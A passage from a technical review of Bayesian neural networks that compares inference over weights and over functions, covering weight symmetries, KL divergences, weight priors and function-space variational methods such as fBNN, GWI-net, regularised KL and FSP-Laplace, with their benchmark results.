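These samplers do not have HMC's guarantee. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method behind the first two rows. The method keeps the puck's energy constant and uses the randomness of minibatches in place of added noise. The paper proves that the samples drift away from the true posterior when this randomness is stronger in some directions than in others, as it usually is, and corrects for this by rescaling the gradients.

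They measured the remaining bias on ten-dimensional distributions with known answers. On a Gaussian that is much wider in some directions than others, with correlated gradient noise, the correction cut the squared bias from 0.50 to 0.055, while full-batch sampling reached 0.0001. The corrected sampler was better than two older minibatch methods, but its gap from full-batch sampling shows that minibatches can greatly reduce accuracy even in ten dimensions.

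A short chain that starts from a trained network may also keep some of that network's properties. Training pushes weights towards zero when the data do not constrain them, and the chain may be too short to spread them out to the width of the prior. The sampler could then do well on corrupted images for the same reason as deep ensembles, rather than because it is closer to the exact posterior.

Other work openly does not try to sample the exact posterior. *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) starts from trained networks and targets a tempered posterior. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that there are no theoretical guarantees for exploring a network's whole posterior, and tests how well samplers explore the neighbourhood of one solution. New samplers that target the full distribution are often tested on much smaller problems. *Entropic Mirror Monte Carlo* (2026), for example, uses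 a network with 550 weights.

Full-batch sampling has become more practical at intermediate sizes. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) systematically studies deep nonlinear networks and concludes that sampling with 10,000 units per layer and 10,000 training examples is within reach. It also found chains whose measurements looked stable for a long time before they moved to a different state, so a flat loss curve does not prove convergence.

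Prediction takes a lot of computation even when sampling takes little, because every sample is a separate network. HMC's 720 samples require 720 passes for each new photograph. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that predictions from current sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as those from an ordinary one, and they want researchers to find ways to compress the samples. They also accept that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large network with a realistic amount of computation, and they defend sampling as a better approximation, not an exact method.

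## Arguments for and against taking functions as the target

HMC samples a network's weights, but most users only need its predictions. Many researchers therefore argue for working with functions directly, either by putting the prior on functions or by judging an approximation by the functions it produces. The arguments concern priors, approximations and convergence checks, because exact inference gives the same predictions whether it is done over weights or functions.

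### Exact inference over weights or functions

The posterior probability of a set of functions is the total posterior probability of all the weight settings that produce them. Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, note that the average prediction is therefore the same in both spaces:

∫ f(x, w) p(w | D) dw = ∫ f(x) p(f | D) df

The two-weight network f(x) = v·u·x from the background section shows this. A sampler could draw u and v from their posterior and multiply each pair to get a slope. A modeller could instead put a prior directly on the slope, using the distribution of the product of two standard Gaussians, and apply Bayes' rule to that single number. Both procedures give the same distribution over slopes, but the second avoids the two separate peaks in the distribution over weights.

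Anyone arguing for inference over functions therefore has to show that inference over weights makes it harder to choose a good prior, find a good approximation or tell whether a sampler has converged.

### Many weight settings for one function

Reordering hidden units and flipping their signs, described in the background section, gives a layer of ten tanh units about 3.7 billion equivalent weight settings. A layer of 50 has 50! × 2⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁷⁹, and a layer of 128 has 1.31 × 10²⁵⁴ (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*). The total for a deeper network is the product of the numbers for its layers.

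These copies do not affect exact predictions. Under the usual priors, every copy of a weight setting has the same posterior density and the same output, so averaging over one representative from each group of copies gives the same prediction as averaging over all of them. Wiese and colleagues therefore regard the symmetries as benign, and recommend running many short chains to find different functions instead of one long chain. They report better predictions this way than with standard sampling or with approximations around a single peak. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (2019), by contrast, describes the symmetries as a source of many equally likely peaks, and notes that constraining the weights to remove them can help chains explore.

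Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, found another kind of redundancy, which appears when a network has more hidden units than the true function needs. Suppose that one ReLU unit with input weights u and output weight v is enough. Two units can replace it, with weights √c·u and √c·v for the first and √(1−c)·u and √(1−c)·v for the second. Their joint output is

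c·v·h(u·x) + (1 − c)·v·h(u·x) = v·h(u·x)

for any c between 0 and 1. The sum of squared weights is also the same for every c, so a Gaussian prior does not favour any particular split. The data can't determine c either, because the function never changes.

Rügamer derives the distribution of the share c in the limit of unlimited data. With five inputs and two units sharing the work, c has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.19. He tested the theory on networks with 5 to 40 hidden units, fitted to between 64 and 16,384 observations generated by a network with five units. The sampled shares closely matched the predicted distribution. In the fitted networks with five units, the predictions converged to the truth as data accumulated. The total variance of the weights, pooled across chains, stayed roughly constant, but the variance within a single ordering of the units went to zero.

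Rügamer counts this leftover variance as epistemic uncertainty. But if epistemic uncertainty means not knowing which function is right, none remains, and the variance comes from describing the function by its weights. The variance still matters when a method uses the weights themselves. In continual learning, for example, a network learns a series of tasks, and some methods protect the weights that appear most important to earlier tasks. Rügamer found that the extra variance distorted the importance estimates and made the updates too restrictive, and that correcting for it helped the network adapt. He concludes that working in function space largely avoids the problem.

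### Agreement between sampling chains

Redundant weights also make it harder to check whether a sampler has converged. A standard diagnostic, R̂, compares the variance of the samples pooled across chains with the average variance within each chain. It is near 1 when the chains are sampling similar distributions and large when they have settled in different regions.

In the two-weight network, suppose one chain samples the peak where u and v are both positive and another samples the peak where both are negative. The pooled samples of u then have about six times the variance of the samples in either chain, so u fails the test badly. The slope uv has the same distribution in both chains and passes, so u's failure does not indicate a problem for anyone who only wants predictions.

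Izmailov and colleagues used R̂ to compare the HMC chains described in the previous section. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted class probabilities on CIFAR-10 test photographs and 98% of those on film reviews. It was also small for most weights, but very large for some. With a fixed amount of computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one.

This is good evidence for checking convergence on predictions. Rügamer's theory also supports it. A typical small-step sampler almost never moves from one ordering of the hidden units to another, so weights from separate chains should differ even if each chain has found the right functions. But about 9% of the CIFAR-10 probabilities did not pass, and the test inputs came from the same source as the training data. Chains that agree on those inputs could still differ on unfamiliar ones, where the spread of the functions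 matters most.

The HMC results are weaker evidence for replacing inference over weights. The sampler ran entirely in weight space, and its predictions still mostly converged.

### KL divergence between functions and between weights

Symmetries do more harm when the posterior is approximated. Variational inference penalises an approximation q for its KL divergence from the prior p. *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (Burt, Ober and colleagues, 2020) shows that if q and p use the same network architecture, the divergence between their distributions over functions never exceeds the divergence between their distributions over weights.

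The reason is that the weights determine the function, so the divergence between the weights splits into two parts:

KL( q(w) ‖ p(w) ) = KL( q(f) ‖ p(f) ) + E_q[ KL( q(w | f) ‖ p(w | f) ) ]

The last term compares how q and p distribute probability among the weight settings that produce the same function. Like any KL divergence, it cannot be negative. This is a case of the data processing inequality, by which applying the same transformation to two random variables cannot make their distributions easier to tell apart.

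Suppose a model has only three weight settings, and two of them give the same function.

| Weight setting | Function | Prior p | Approximation q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| A′ | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The divergence is 0.747 between the distributions over weights and 0.193 between the distributions over functions. The difference, 0.554, comes from choosing A over A′, which has no effect on any prediction. If every weight setting gave a different function, the two divergences would be equal, as they are for Bayesian linear regression with linearly independent features.

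The data term of the ELBO depends only on the functions, so a smaller KL penalty gives a tighter bound on the log marginal likelihood. The function-space bound also does not depend on how the modeller parametrises the network.

The extra penalty can change which approximation scores best. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022) compares a mean-field Gaussian with a mixture of all its equivalent copies. Under conditions that hold for reordered units, the two fit the training data equally well, but the single Gaussian has a higher penalty. If the copies do not overlap, the difference is the logarithm of their number. For 50 tanh units that is log(3 × 10⁷⁹) ≈ 183, the same as losing 0.18 of log-likelihood on each of 1,000 observations.

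The difference shrinks to zero if the Gaussian widens until it matches the prior, because the prior is already symmetric. The ELBO therefore rewards the approximation for ignoring the data. This is one reason mean-field networks underfit small datasets, and it may explain why very wide ones can ignore the data altogether, as Coker and colleagues proved.

Kurle and colleagues also studied a linear model in which the effect can be calculated exactly. The prediction is the average of K weights, f = (w₁ + … + w_K)/K, and each weight has prior variance K, so f has prior variance 1 for every K. Changing K changes the number of weights but not the prior distribution over functions. After one observation with noise variance 0.01, the exact posterior variance of f is 0.0099. The best mean-field approximation gives the following.

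| Number of weights K | Exact variance of f | Mean-field variance of f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 0.91 |

The mean-field approximation gives the correct mean prediction for every K, but its variance approaches the prior variance as K grows. The observation constrains only the sum of the weights, and the approximation cannot represent this constraint because it treats the weights as independent. Approximating the distribution of f directly would give the exact answer for every K.

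This linear example is the clearest case for function space, but it does not show that the idea works for real networks. Here f is a single number with a known Gaussian prior, whereas a network has an output at every possible input. The KL divergence between two distributions over a network's functions has no general formula, and it can be infinite, for example when the prior is a GP and the approximation is a network. A Gaussian over the weights that kept their correlations would also solve the linear example.

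Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) defend Bayesian neural networks in *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, but they call this dependence on the parametrisation arguably the most fundamental flaw of Laplace and variational approximations.

### Priors over weights

Neal complained that a prior over weights has no obvious relation to what anyone knows about the problem. His complaint applies even to a common default that looks modest, an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 for every weight. Foong, Burt and colleagues point out that in a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, this default gives the output a prior standard deviation of the order of 1,000 when the input is zero, whereas outputs normalised in the usual way have a standard deviation of 1.

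The variance grows from layer to layer. At a zero input, each first-layer unit receives only its bias, which has variance 1. A ReLU unit passes on half of the mean square of what it receives, and each unit in the next layer sums 50 such signals and adds its own bias. The variance V therefore becomes 1 + 25V at every layer:

1 → 26 → 651 → 16,276 → 406,901

The output's variance gives a standard deviation of about 640, so error bars far from the data would be hundreds of times wider than the data's spread.

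The output scale can be fixed by dividing the prior variance of each weight by the number of inputs to its layer, as in the infinite-width proof. Foong, Burt and colleagues use this scaling. With a weight variance of 1/50 and the bias unchanged, the variance V becomes 1 + V/2 at each layer, and the output has a standard deviation of 1.4. This fixes only the scale, so a modeller still has to sample functions to see whether they are smooth, periodic or flat outside the data.

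#### The case for vague weight priors

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, agree that only the prior over functions matters, but argue that broad Gaussian priors on the weights already give a useful one because the architecture supplies the structure. A convolutional network, for example, treats a shifted object much like the original even when its weights are random. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) also argues that a vague prior over weights does not imply a vague prior over functions.

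Ulyanov and colleagues found in 2018 that randomly initialised convolutional networks could remove noise from images and fill in missing parts. Zhang and colleagues found in 2016 that passing CIFAR-10 photographs through an untrained, random convolutional network raised the accuracy of a simple Gaussian kernel method from 54% to 71%. Penalising large weights, which corresponds to narrowing the prior, raised accuracy by only two more percentage points.

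Wilson and Izmailov also drew random weights for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and measured the correlation between its outputs for pairs of MNIST digits. Pairs from the same class had higher correlations than pairs from different classes at every prior scale they tried. A kernel on raw pixels might show the same pattern, because two sevens overlap more than a seven and a zero. The jump from 54% to 71% is stronger evidence that the architecture measures similarity better than pixels do.

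They also replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. The approximate marginal likelihood of both a GP and a Bayesian ResNet-20 fell as the share of random labels rose, so both priors assign higher probability to structured labels than to noise.

In the debate over cold posteriors, Wenzel and colleagues found that a single network drawn from a broad Gaussian prior assigns nearly all photographs to the same class, which few people would believe in advance. Wilson and Izmailov reproduced this result but attributed it to the prior's large variance. If the scores for the classes differ by 20 or more, the network gives one class a probability of almost 1. With a smaller prior variance, which users can choose by cross-validation, each random network spread its predictions over the classes. Even with the larger variance, the average prediction over many random networks was reasonable, and the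 posterior quickly corrected the scale once there were data.

Izmailov and colleagues give a related explanation for why HMC's classification results depended so little on the prior variance. Once a typical network's probabilities are close to 0 or 1, larger weights hardly change them. Regression predictions do not saturate in this way, so a prior standard deviation of 640 harms them far more.

These results mostly concern accuracy and similarity on familiar kinds of data, and they provide little evidence about error bars in regions without data, where the prior matters most. HMC's failure on corrupted images is a clear counterexample in such regions, because the architecture did not prevent the damage from random weights on dead pixels. The remedy was a different weight prior, chosen to make the function behave as intended. A modeller can therefore keep a prior on the weights and judge it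 by the functions it produces.

Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues take a similar middle position. They accept that the architecture gives the prior many desirable properties and that priors on weights are difficult to design. They also warn that function-space priors can lead to ill-defined objectives or require computationally intensive GP approximations.

### The most likely function and the most likely weights

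Most practitioners train one network instead of averaging over a posterior. Ordinary training with a penalty on squared weights finds the weights with the highest posterior density, at least locally, and the result depends on which variables the modeller chooses as parameters. In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, the model's output includes a bump of height exp(θ), where θ has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.2. Under this prior, the most likely θ is 0, which gives a height of 1, but the probability density of the height itself is greatest at 0.24. Both answers are correct for the variable they use. They differ because changing variables stretches some regions and compresses others, which changes the density. The mean height is 2.05 whichever variable is used.

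Qiu and colleagues investigated whether training should look for the most likely function instead. The log prior density of a function is, up to a constant,

log p(w) − ½ log det E[ g(x) g(x)ᵀ ]

where g(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights and the expectation is over a chosen distribution of inputs. The second term corrects for the stretching. It favours weights whose small changes barely affect the output.

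In a test on a sum of waves with adjustable amplitudes, the function-based method gave lower test error than ordinary training across a wide range of sample sizes. Ordinary training overfitted the noise when there were few observations, while the function-based method's training error stayed near the true noise level. However, the model's prior and noise level matched the way the data were generated, and the input distribution matched the test inputs. Overstating the noise tenfold made the most likely function underfit badly, while ordinary training was much less affected.

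The method also has a flaw that affects almost every neural network. Suppose two hidden units have identical weights. Slightly raising a weight in one and lowering the corresponding weight in the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, so the determinant is zero and the density is infinite. The method would then select this function whatever the data are. Qiu and colleagues prove that this happens at any weight setting that a symmetry of the network leaves unchanged.

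The two-weight network has the same problem. Flipping the signs of both weights leaves the function and the point u = v = 0 unchanged. The product of two standard Gaussians has infinite density at zero, so the slope with the highest posterior density is 0 even after observing y = 1 at x = 1. But the posterior probability that the slope lies within 0.01 of zero is less than one in 10²¹. The most likely weights give a slope of 0.99, which is also the posterior mean slope.

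Adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix removes the infinities. For large networks, Qiu and colleagues replace the determinant with a penalty on how much the output changes when random noise is added to the weights. This approximation had lower error than ordinary training on seven of eight regression datasets. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 96.3% to 96.4% and reduced expected calibration error from 2.6% to 2.1%. Qiu and colleagues expect more than these small gains only where the prior is well motivated. They also question how much the dependence on parametrisation matters in practice, since networks and training methods have been developed around the standard parametrisations.

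The most likely function was not reliably closer to the posterior average than the most likely weights were. In the bump example, it was closer only when the prior was broad. The problem is using a single peak to represent a whole distribution, and moving from weights to functions does not solve it.

### Whether a posterior measures uncertainty at all

Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, object to both approaches. Bayes' rule, they note, is the solution to an optimisation problem. Among all distributions q over functions, the posterior minimises

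E_q[ −log p(D | f) ] + KL( q ‖ p )

where p is the prior. Nothing in this objective refers to how often an interval contains the truth. They therefore interpret the posterior as a weighted ensemble of models. On this view, a 90% interval shows where 90% of the ensemble's weighted predictions fall, and becomes a statement about uncertainty only after a frequentist check.

One proposal is to judge a prior by the coverage of the resulting intervals over repeated training sets and new observations. This can be measured by the average coverage, the worst-case coverage, or the share of training sets for which coverage is adequate.

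Their simulations used linear regression with 20 coefficients, 30 observations and known noise. The true coefficients came from a standard Gaussian, while the prior was centred at values from −10 to 10 with variance 2. Coverage of the nominal 90% intervals fell to about 50% as the prior moved away from zero. Widening the intervals using 30 further observations restored 90% coverage for priors centred between −5 and 5. When the model also lacked an important variable, the widened intervals came closer to 90% coverage than the original ones but still fell short.

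The uncorrected intervals covered less than 90% even with the prior centred at zero. That prior is broader than the distribution of the true coefficients, so exact intervals should cover at least 90% on average. The shortfall may come from the numerical approximation or from averaging only ten repetitions, so it is not good evidence against Bayes' rule.

Their argument is also too strong as a general claim. The average-coverage proof for exact posteriors shows that Bayesian intervals have the stated coverage when the true function is a draw from the prior. This guarantee holds even though the same distribution also solves an optimisation problem. But the condition is rarely met exactly, and for neural networks the data may not make up for a poor prior. Nickl described convergence to nominal coverage for models with a fixed number of parameters, but this result, known as the Bernstein–von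 Mises theorem, requires that the data can identify the parameters, and they cannot identify the weights of a large network.

Intervals from a GP, a Bayesian network and a prior placed directly on functions all need the same checking. A function-space prior may be easier to understand, but the coverage of its intervals still depends on whether the prior suits the data.

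## Methods that infer functions directly, and their trials

A GP prior lets the modeller specify that a function is smooth or periodic, and a neural network can train on small batches of data. Several methods try to combine these advantages by training a network to approximate the posterior under a GP prior. Variational inference then requires comparing a distribution over networks with a GP, which turned out to be harder than it first seemed.

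### Functional variational Bayesian neural networks

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, replaced the prior on weights with a GP prior p(f). Their approximation q is still a network with an independent Gaussian for each weight, but training maximises an ELBO over functions:

E_q[ log p(D | f) ] − KL( q(f) ‖ p(f) )

The program estimates the data term by drawing weights and running the network. The penalty is harder to compute because a function has values at infinitely many inputs. Sun and colleagues proved that the penalty equals the supremum of the KL divergence between the function values of q and p over all finite sets of inputs. Adding an input to a set never lowers the divergence.

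They first tried a second optimiser that searched for the inputs where the divergence was largest. It was likely to pick inputs near the training data, where the posterior differs most from the prior, so nothing made the network follow the prior elsewhere. They then drew a new set of inputs at each training step, some from the training data and the rest at random from a box twice as wide as the data in each dimension. The density of the network's outputs has no formula, so the program estimates the gradient of the log density from samples.

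One test used 20 noisy observations of a one-dimensional sine wave, with a gap in the middle. Ordinary mean-field inference could not fit them. With its KL penalty reduced to a thousandth, it fitted the observations but did not continue the pattern. The functional network (fBNN), whose prior had a periodic kernel, made nearly the same predictions as the exact GP, with slightly narrower error bars. Its ReLU units are not periodic, so the pattern came from the prior.

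The fBNN had a better average log-likelihood than mean-field inference on four of five small regression datasets. The largest gains were on yacht (−1.03 against −2.41) and energy (−0.68 against −1.50). On five larger datasets, with 11,934 to 241,600 observations, it was better on two, equal on one and worse on two.

Sun and colleagues also tested the fBNN on contextual bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly sees a description of a situation, chooses an action and observes only that action's reward. The score is the reward lost, as a percentage of the loss from choosing at random. Over six problems, mean-field inference lost 52.7% with 50 hidden units and 66.2% with 500, while the fBNN lost 41.9% and 41.3%. Widening the fBNN did not increase its loss because its prior over functions stayed the same. The GP that supplied this prior and Monte Carlo dropout both lost 41.7%, so the fBNN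 hardly improved on the GP.

### Why the KL divergence from a Gaussian process is infinite

Sun and colleagues noted that the KL divergence over functions might be infinite. Burt and colleagues proved that it is infinite between a network with any of the usual activation functions and any non-degenerate GP. A GP is non-degenerate if there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs at which no function value is determined by the others. The squared exponential kernel gives such a GP.

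The reason is easiest to see in a plane. Let p be a Gaussian over two numbers, each with variance 1. It covers the whole plane and gives any single line a probability of zero. Let q have variance 1 for one number and 0 for the other, so that all its probability lies on a line. Then q puts probability where p puts none, and the divergence is infinite. If the second variance of q is a small number ε instead of 0, the divergence is

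KL = ½ (ε − 1 − log ε)

which is 0.70 for ε = 0.1, 4.1 for ε = 0.0001 and 8.7 for ε = 10⁻⁸.

The divergence is likewise infinite for a model with finitely many weights. For the straight-line model f(x) = w₀ + w₁x, the combination f(−1) − 2f(0) + f(1) is zero for every setting of the weights. Under the squared exponential kernel from the background section, the same combination is Gaussian with standard deviation 1.19, so it is exactly zero with probability zero. Three inputs therefore make the divergence infinite for a model with two weights. The general proof uses k + 1 inputs for a network with k weights, because the possible outputs then have zero volume in a space of k + 1 dimensions.

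The divergence between the distributions over functions defined by two networks can also be infinite. If the weight distributions have densities, a network with one input and one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units almost always produces a function with 51 straight pieces, while one with 51 units almost always produces 52, so the divergence between them is infinite. Burt and colleagues conjecture that this holds for most pairs of different architectures.

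An approximation to a GP can be good even when its divergence from the GP is infinite. Burt and colleagues point out that random features, which like networks have finitely many weights, can approximate a GP well. But the objective is minus infinity for every network, so it cannot be used to distinguish good approximations from bad ones.

### Overfitting with sampled inputs

Training on sampled inputs keeps the penalty finite because each set of inputs is small. On the small regression datasets, Sun and colleagues used 25 inputs at a time, far fewer than the number of weights. With this method, the penalty depends on how many inputs the user samples.

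Burt and colleagues measured the error from computing the penalty on a finite set of inputs. They used Bayesian linear regression, where the exact posterior is known and the divergence over functions is finite. They first generated 40 noisy observations from a model with 20 bump-shaped features and computed the penalty on sets of 10 inputs. Optimizing the resulting objectives led to overfitting. They then fitted three real datasets, with 100 features and sets of 80 inputs. Drawing a new set at each step came closer to the exact posterior than keeping one fixed set, but it still overfitted. Estimating the gradients from samples, as Sun and colleagues do, generally moved the result further from the exact posterior.

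The earlier example of a single noisy measurement y, for which the exact posterior has mean 0.8y and variance 0.2, shows why. If the penalty never covers the measured input, and function values at other inputs carry no information about the value there, only the data term affects the approximation at that input, and the best approximation has mean y and variance zero. If the penalty covers the input in half of the training steps, the best approximation has mean 0.89y and variance 0.11, which is the exact posterior after two independent measurements that both gave y.

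Sun and colleagues knew that sampled sets underestimate the divergence, so they gave the penalty more weight, as if the dataset were no larger than one batch. If the divergence were exact, this weighting would make 1,000 observations in batches of 20 count as only 20, and the error bars would be too wide. The underestimate and the extra weight have opposite effects, but nothing ensures that they cancel. The benchmark left out this adjustment, so its results do not show how well the adjustment works.

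### A prior from the same network

The simplest way to keep the divergence over functions finite is to use the same architecture for the prior and the approximation, since the divergence over weights is then an upper bound on it. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a three-step method on this in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*.

1. They choose a Gaussian prior over the weights, which gives a prior over functions.
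2. They linearise the network around the mean weights of the prior and, separately, around those of the approximation. The function values at any finite set of inputs are then Gaussian under both, and the divergence has a formula.
3. At each training step, they sample several sets of inputs, called context points, and use the largest divergence among them.

To save computation, they calculate the covariance from the last layer only and represent the earlier layers by a single random draw.

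The prior still comes from weights, so the modeller cannot simply choose a kernel. The linearisation can also misrepresent a wide prior. In the two-weight network f(x) = v·u·x, a standard Gaussian prior has mean u = v = 0, where the gradient with respect to both weights is zero. The linearised prior therefore puts all its probability on a slope of 0, although the true prior slope has variance 1. Rudner and colleagues note that the approximation is more accurate when the weights have smaller variances.

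They trained image classifiers on FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and on CIFAR-10, with ten runs of each. The table gives accuracy followed by expected calibration error.

| Method | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.7%, 0.037 | 93.2%, 0.043 |
| Mean-field inference | 91.0%, 0.038 | 90.0%, 0.040 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.6%, 0.012 | 93.6%, 0.040 |
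| Function-space method | 93.5%, 0.010 | 93.6%, 0.026 |
| Deep ensemble | 92.5%, 0.019 | 95.1%, 0.019 |

The function-space method clearly improved on mean-field inference, which uses the same independent Gaussians for the weights. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble was more accurate and better calibrated, but it takes several times as much computation.

Rudner and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease in retina scans from the United States, then tested them on similar scans and on scans from India taken with different equipment. The function-space method did well on both, and only Monte Carlo dropout did better.

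### Wasserstein distance

Another repair keeps the GP prior but replaces the KL divergence. Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic, in *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces*, use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the probability of one distribution to turn it into the other. For two Gaussians over a single number, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it is

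W = √( (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)² )

In the plane example, the distance between the Gaussian on the line and the one that covers the plane is 1. Similar formulas hold for GPs, and Wild and colleagues use the training inputs to approximate the distance.

Wild and colleagues start from the optimisation view of Bayes' rule in the previous section and argue that a modeller whose prior and likelihood are imperfect may change the penalty. The best solution is then no longer the Bayesian posterior, even when the prior and likelihood are right. For the single measurement used earlier, with y = 1, minimising their loss gives a mean of 0.82, close to the exact 0.8, but a variance of only 0.03 instead of 0.2. The solution also depends on the units, because switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the Wasserstein distance by 100. With a KL penalty, the switch would not change the balance between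 the penalty and the data term.

Their main method, GWI-net, uses a neural network for the mean of the predictions and a sparse GP for the variance. The network therefore has a single setting of its weights, and the error bars come from the GP's kernel. Cinquin and Bamler (2024) point out in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence* that this kernel can be a poor match for the network.

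Wild and colleagues tested GWI-net on nine regression datasets, with ten random splits of each. Its average rank among eight methods was 2.06, compared with 7 for mean-field inference. Most of the results for the other methods came from an earlier paper. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, on the five datasets small enough for an exact GP.

| Dataset | Mean-field inference | fBNN | GWI-net | Exact GP |
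|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.76 | 2.30 | 2.27 | 2.46 |
| Concrete | 3.28 | 3.09 | 2.64 | 3.05 |
| Energy | 2.17 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Red wine | 1.01 | 1.04 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Yacht | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.29 | 0.10 |

The exact GP outperformed the fBNN on four datasets and GWI-net on three. Wild and colleagues left it out of the ranking because it takes too much computation on large datasets. That is a fair reason to want an alternative, but the repaired methods are still not reliably better than the GP on the small datasets.

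On CIFAR-10, GWI-net was more accurate than an ordinary network (83.8% against 77.4%) and had a better log-likelihood. But it was much worse at separating CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, with a score of 0.62 against 0.81, where 0.5 is chance.

### Regularised KL divergence

Cinquin and Bamler keep the KL divergence but add a small number γ to every variance in both distributions. In the plane example, the variances are (1, 0) for q and (1, 1) for p. Adding γ = 0.1 turns them into (1.1, 0.1) and (1.1, 1.1), and the divergence becomes

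½ ( 0.1/1.1 − 1 − log(0.1/1.1) ) ≈ 0.74

The value is 1.81 with γ = 0.01 and 11.0 with their setting of γ = 10⁻¹⁰. Each further tenfold reduction in γ adds about 1.15, so the value grows without limit as γ shrinks.

The size of the divergence therefore depends on the choice of γ, but this may do little harm. Suppose that q has an adjustable variance s along the line and 0 across it. The part of the divergence that grows as γ shrinks comes from the direction across the line and does not depend on s, so it adds a constant to the objective and leaves the best s almost unchanged. This argument is not exact for a nonlinear network, which can change the directions it covers as it trains, but it is consistent with Cinquin and Bamler's finding that a wide range of γ works. A large γ, however, weakens the influence of the prior.

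Their method linearises the network around its mean weights, which makes the approximation a GP. At each training step, it samples a set of inputs, computes the covariance matrices of the network and the GP prior at those inputs, adds the regularising term to both diagonals and evaluates the divergence between the two Gaussians. The estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of sampled inputs. Unlike Rudner and colleagues, they also use the linearised network in the data term.

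The choice of network still matters. Small ReLU networks tended to underfit with a smooth GP prior, and their uncertainty collapsed with a rough one. Rough priors also needed more sampled inputs. Networks with hyperbolic tangent units could be smaller and worked with most standard kernels.

Cinquin and Bamler compared six network methods on 11 regression datasets using five-fold cross-validation. Their method had the best average rank on log-likelihood (1.5), ahead of the fBNN (2.0), the linearised Laplace approximation (2.5), Rudner and colleagues' method (2.7) and mean-field inference (3.5). They also report that their method approximated the exact GP posterior more closely than the fBNN did.

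They ran an exact GP on five of the datasets and also tested how well each model's uncertainty separated test data from out-of-distribution inputs. Each cell gives the average log-likelihood, then the accuracy of this separation.

| Dataset | Regularised KL | Mean-field inference | Exact GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −0.73, 0.89 | −1.31, 0.56 | −1.59, 0.95 |
| Concrete | −0.46, 0.66 | −1.35, 0.61 | −2.10, 0.93 |
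| Energy | 1.32, 1.00 | −0.93, 0.68 | −0.21, 1.00 |
| Wine | −1.29, 0.67 | −1.25, 0.54 | −1.22, 0.79 |
| Yacht | 1.06, 0.62 | −1.64, 0.64 | −0.91, 0.79 |

The regularised method had a better log-likelihood than the GP on four of the five datasets, but the GP was at least as good at recognising out-of-distribution inputs on all five. A network that closely matched the GP's posterior would have similar scores to the GP, so the network's better predictions must come partly from differing from that posterior. The GP also did much worse here, relative to the networks, than in Wild and colleagues' table, which suggests that its result depends heavily on how researchers choose its settings.

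### FSP-Laplace

FSP-Laplace, introduced by Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, avoids comparing two distributions. It trains a single network and then adds error bars. The training objective, which the method minimises, is

−log p(D | f) + ½ f(C)ᵀ K(C, C)⁻¹ f(C)

where C is a set of context points, f(C) is the vector of the network's outputs there and K(C, C) is the GP's covariance matrix. The second term measures how surprising the outputs are under a GP prior with mean zero. With the squared exponential kernel and context points at −1 and 1, outputs of (1, 1) cost 0.88 and outputs of (3, −3) cost 10.4. This cost is always finite as long as the covariance matrix is invertible. It can only underestimate the full penalty, because it ignores what the function does between the context points.

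After training, the method linearises the network and applies the Laplace approximation, with the GP prior in place of the usual weight prior. Linearising is essential because the objective depends only on the function, so it has the same value for all weight settings that produce the same function. In the two-weight network, every pair with the same product uv gives the same slope, and these pairs form curves of infinite length. Without linearising, the total probability over the weights would therefore be infinite, and no Gaussian approximation would make sense. After linearising, the method leaves out the weight directions that do not affect the function.

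To compute the error bars, Cinquin and colleagues use many more context points than in training and approximate the large matrices by their most important directions. Rounding errors can still make the variance explode. To prevent this, they drop directions until the posterior variance does not exceed the prior variance at any context point.

FSP-Laplace was tested on two scientific problems where a good kernel is known. One used monthly carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii between 1974 and 2024. FSP-Laplace had a mean squared error of 8.9, compared with 35.7 for the GP, 28.3 for the ordinary Laplace approximation and 38.4 for the fBNN. But the GP had by far the best log-likelihood, −2,124 against −6,015 for FSP-Laplace, because all the networks assumed too little noise.

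The other problem was to predict ocean currents in the Gulf of Mexico from 20 velocity measurements by drifting buoys. Cinquin and Bamler tested the regularised method on the same task, and the GP's scores agree between the two papers, so the table combines results from both.

| Method | Prior | Log-likelihood | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact GP | GP | −0.51 | 0.013 |
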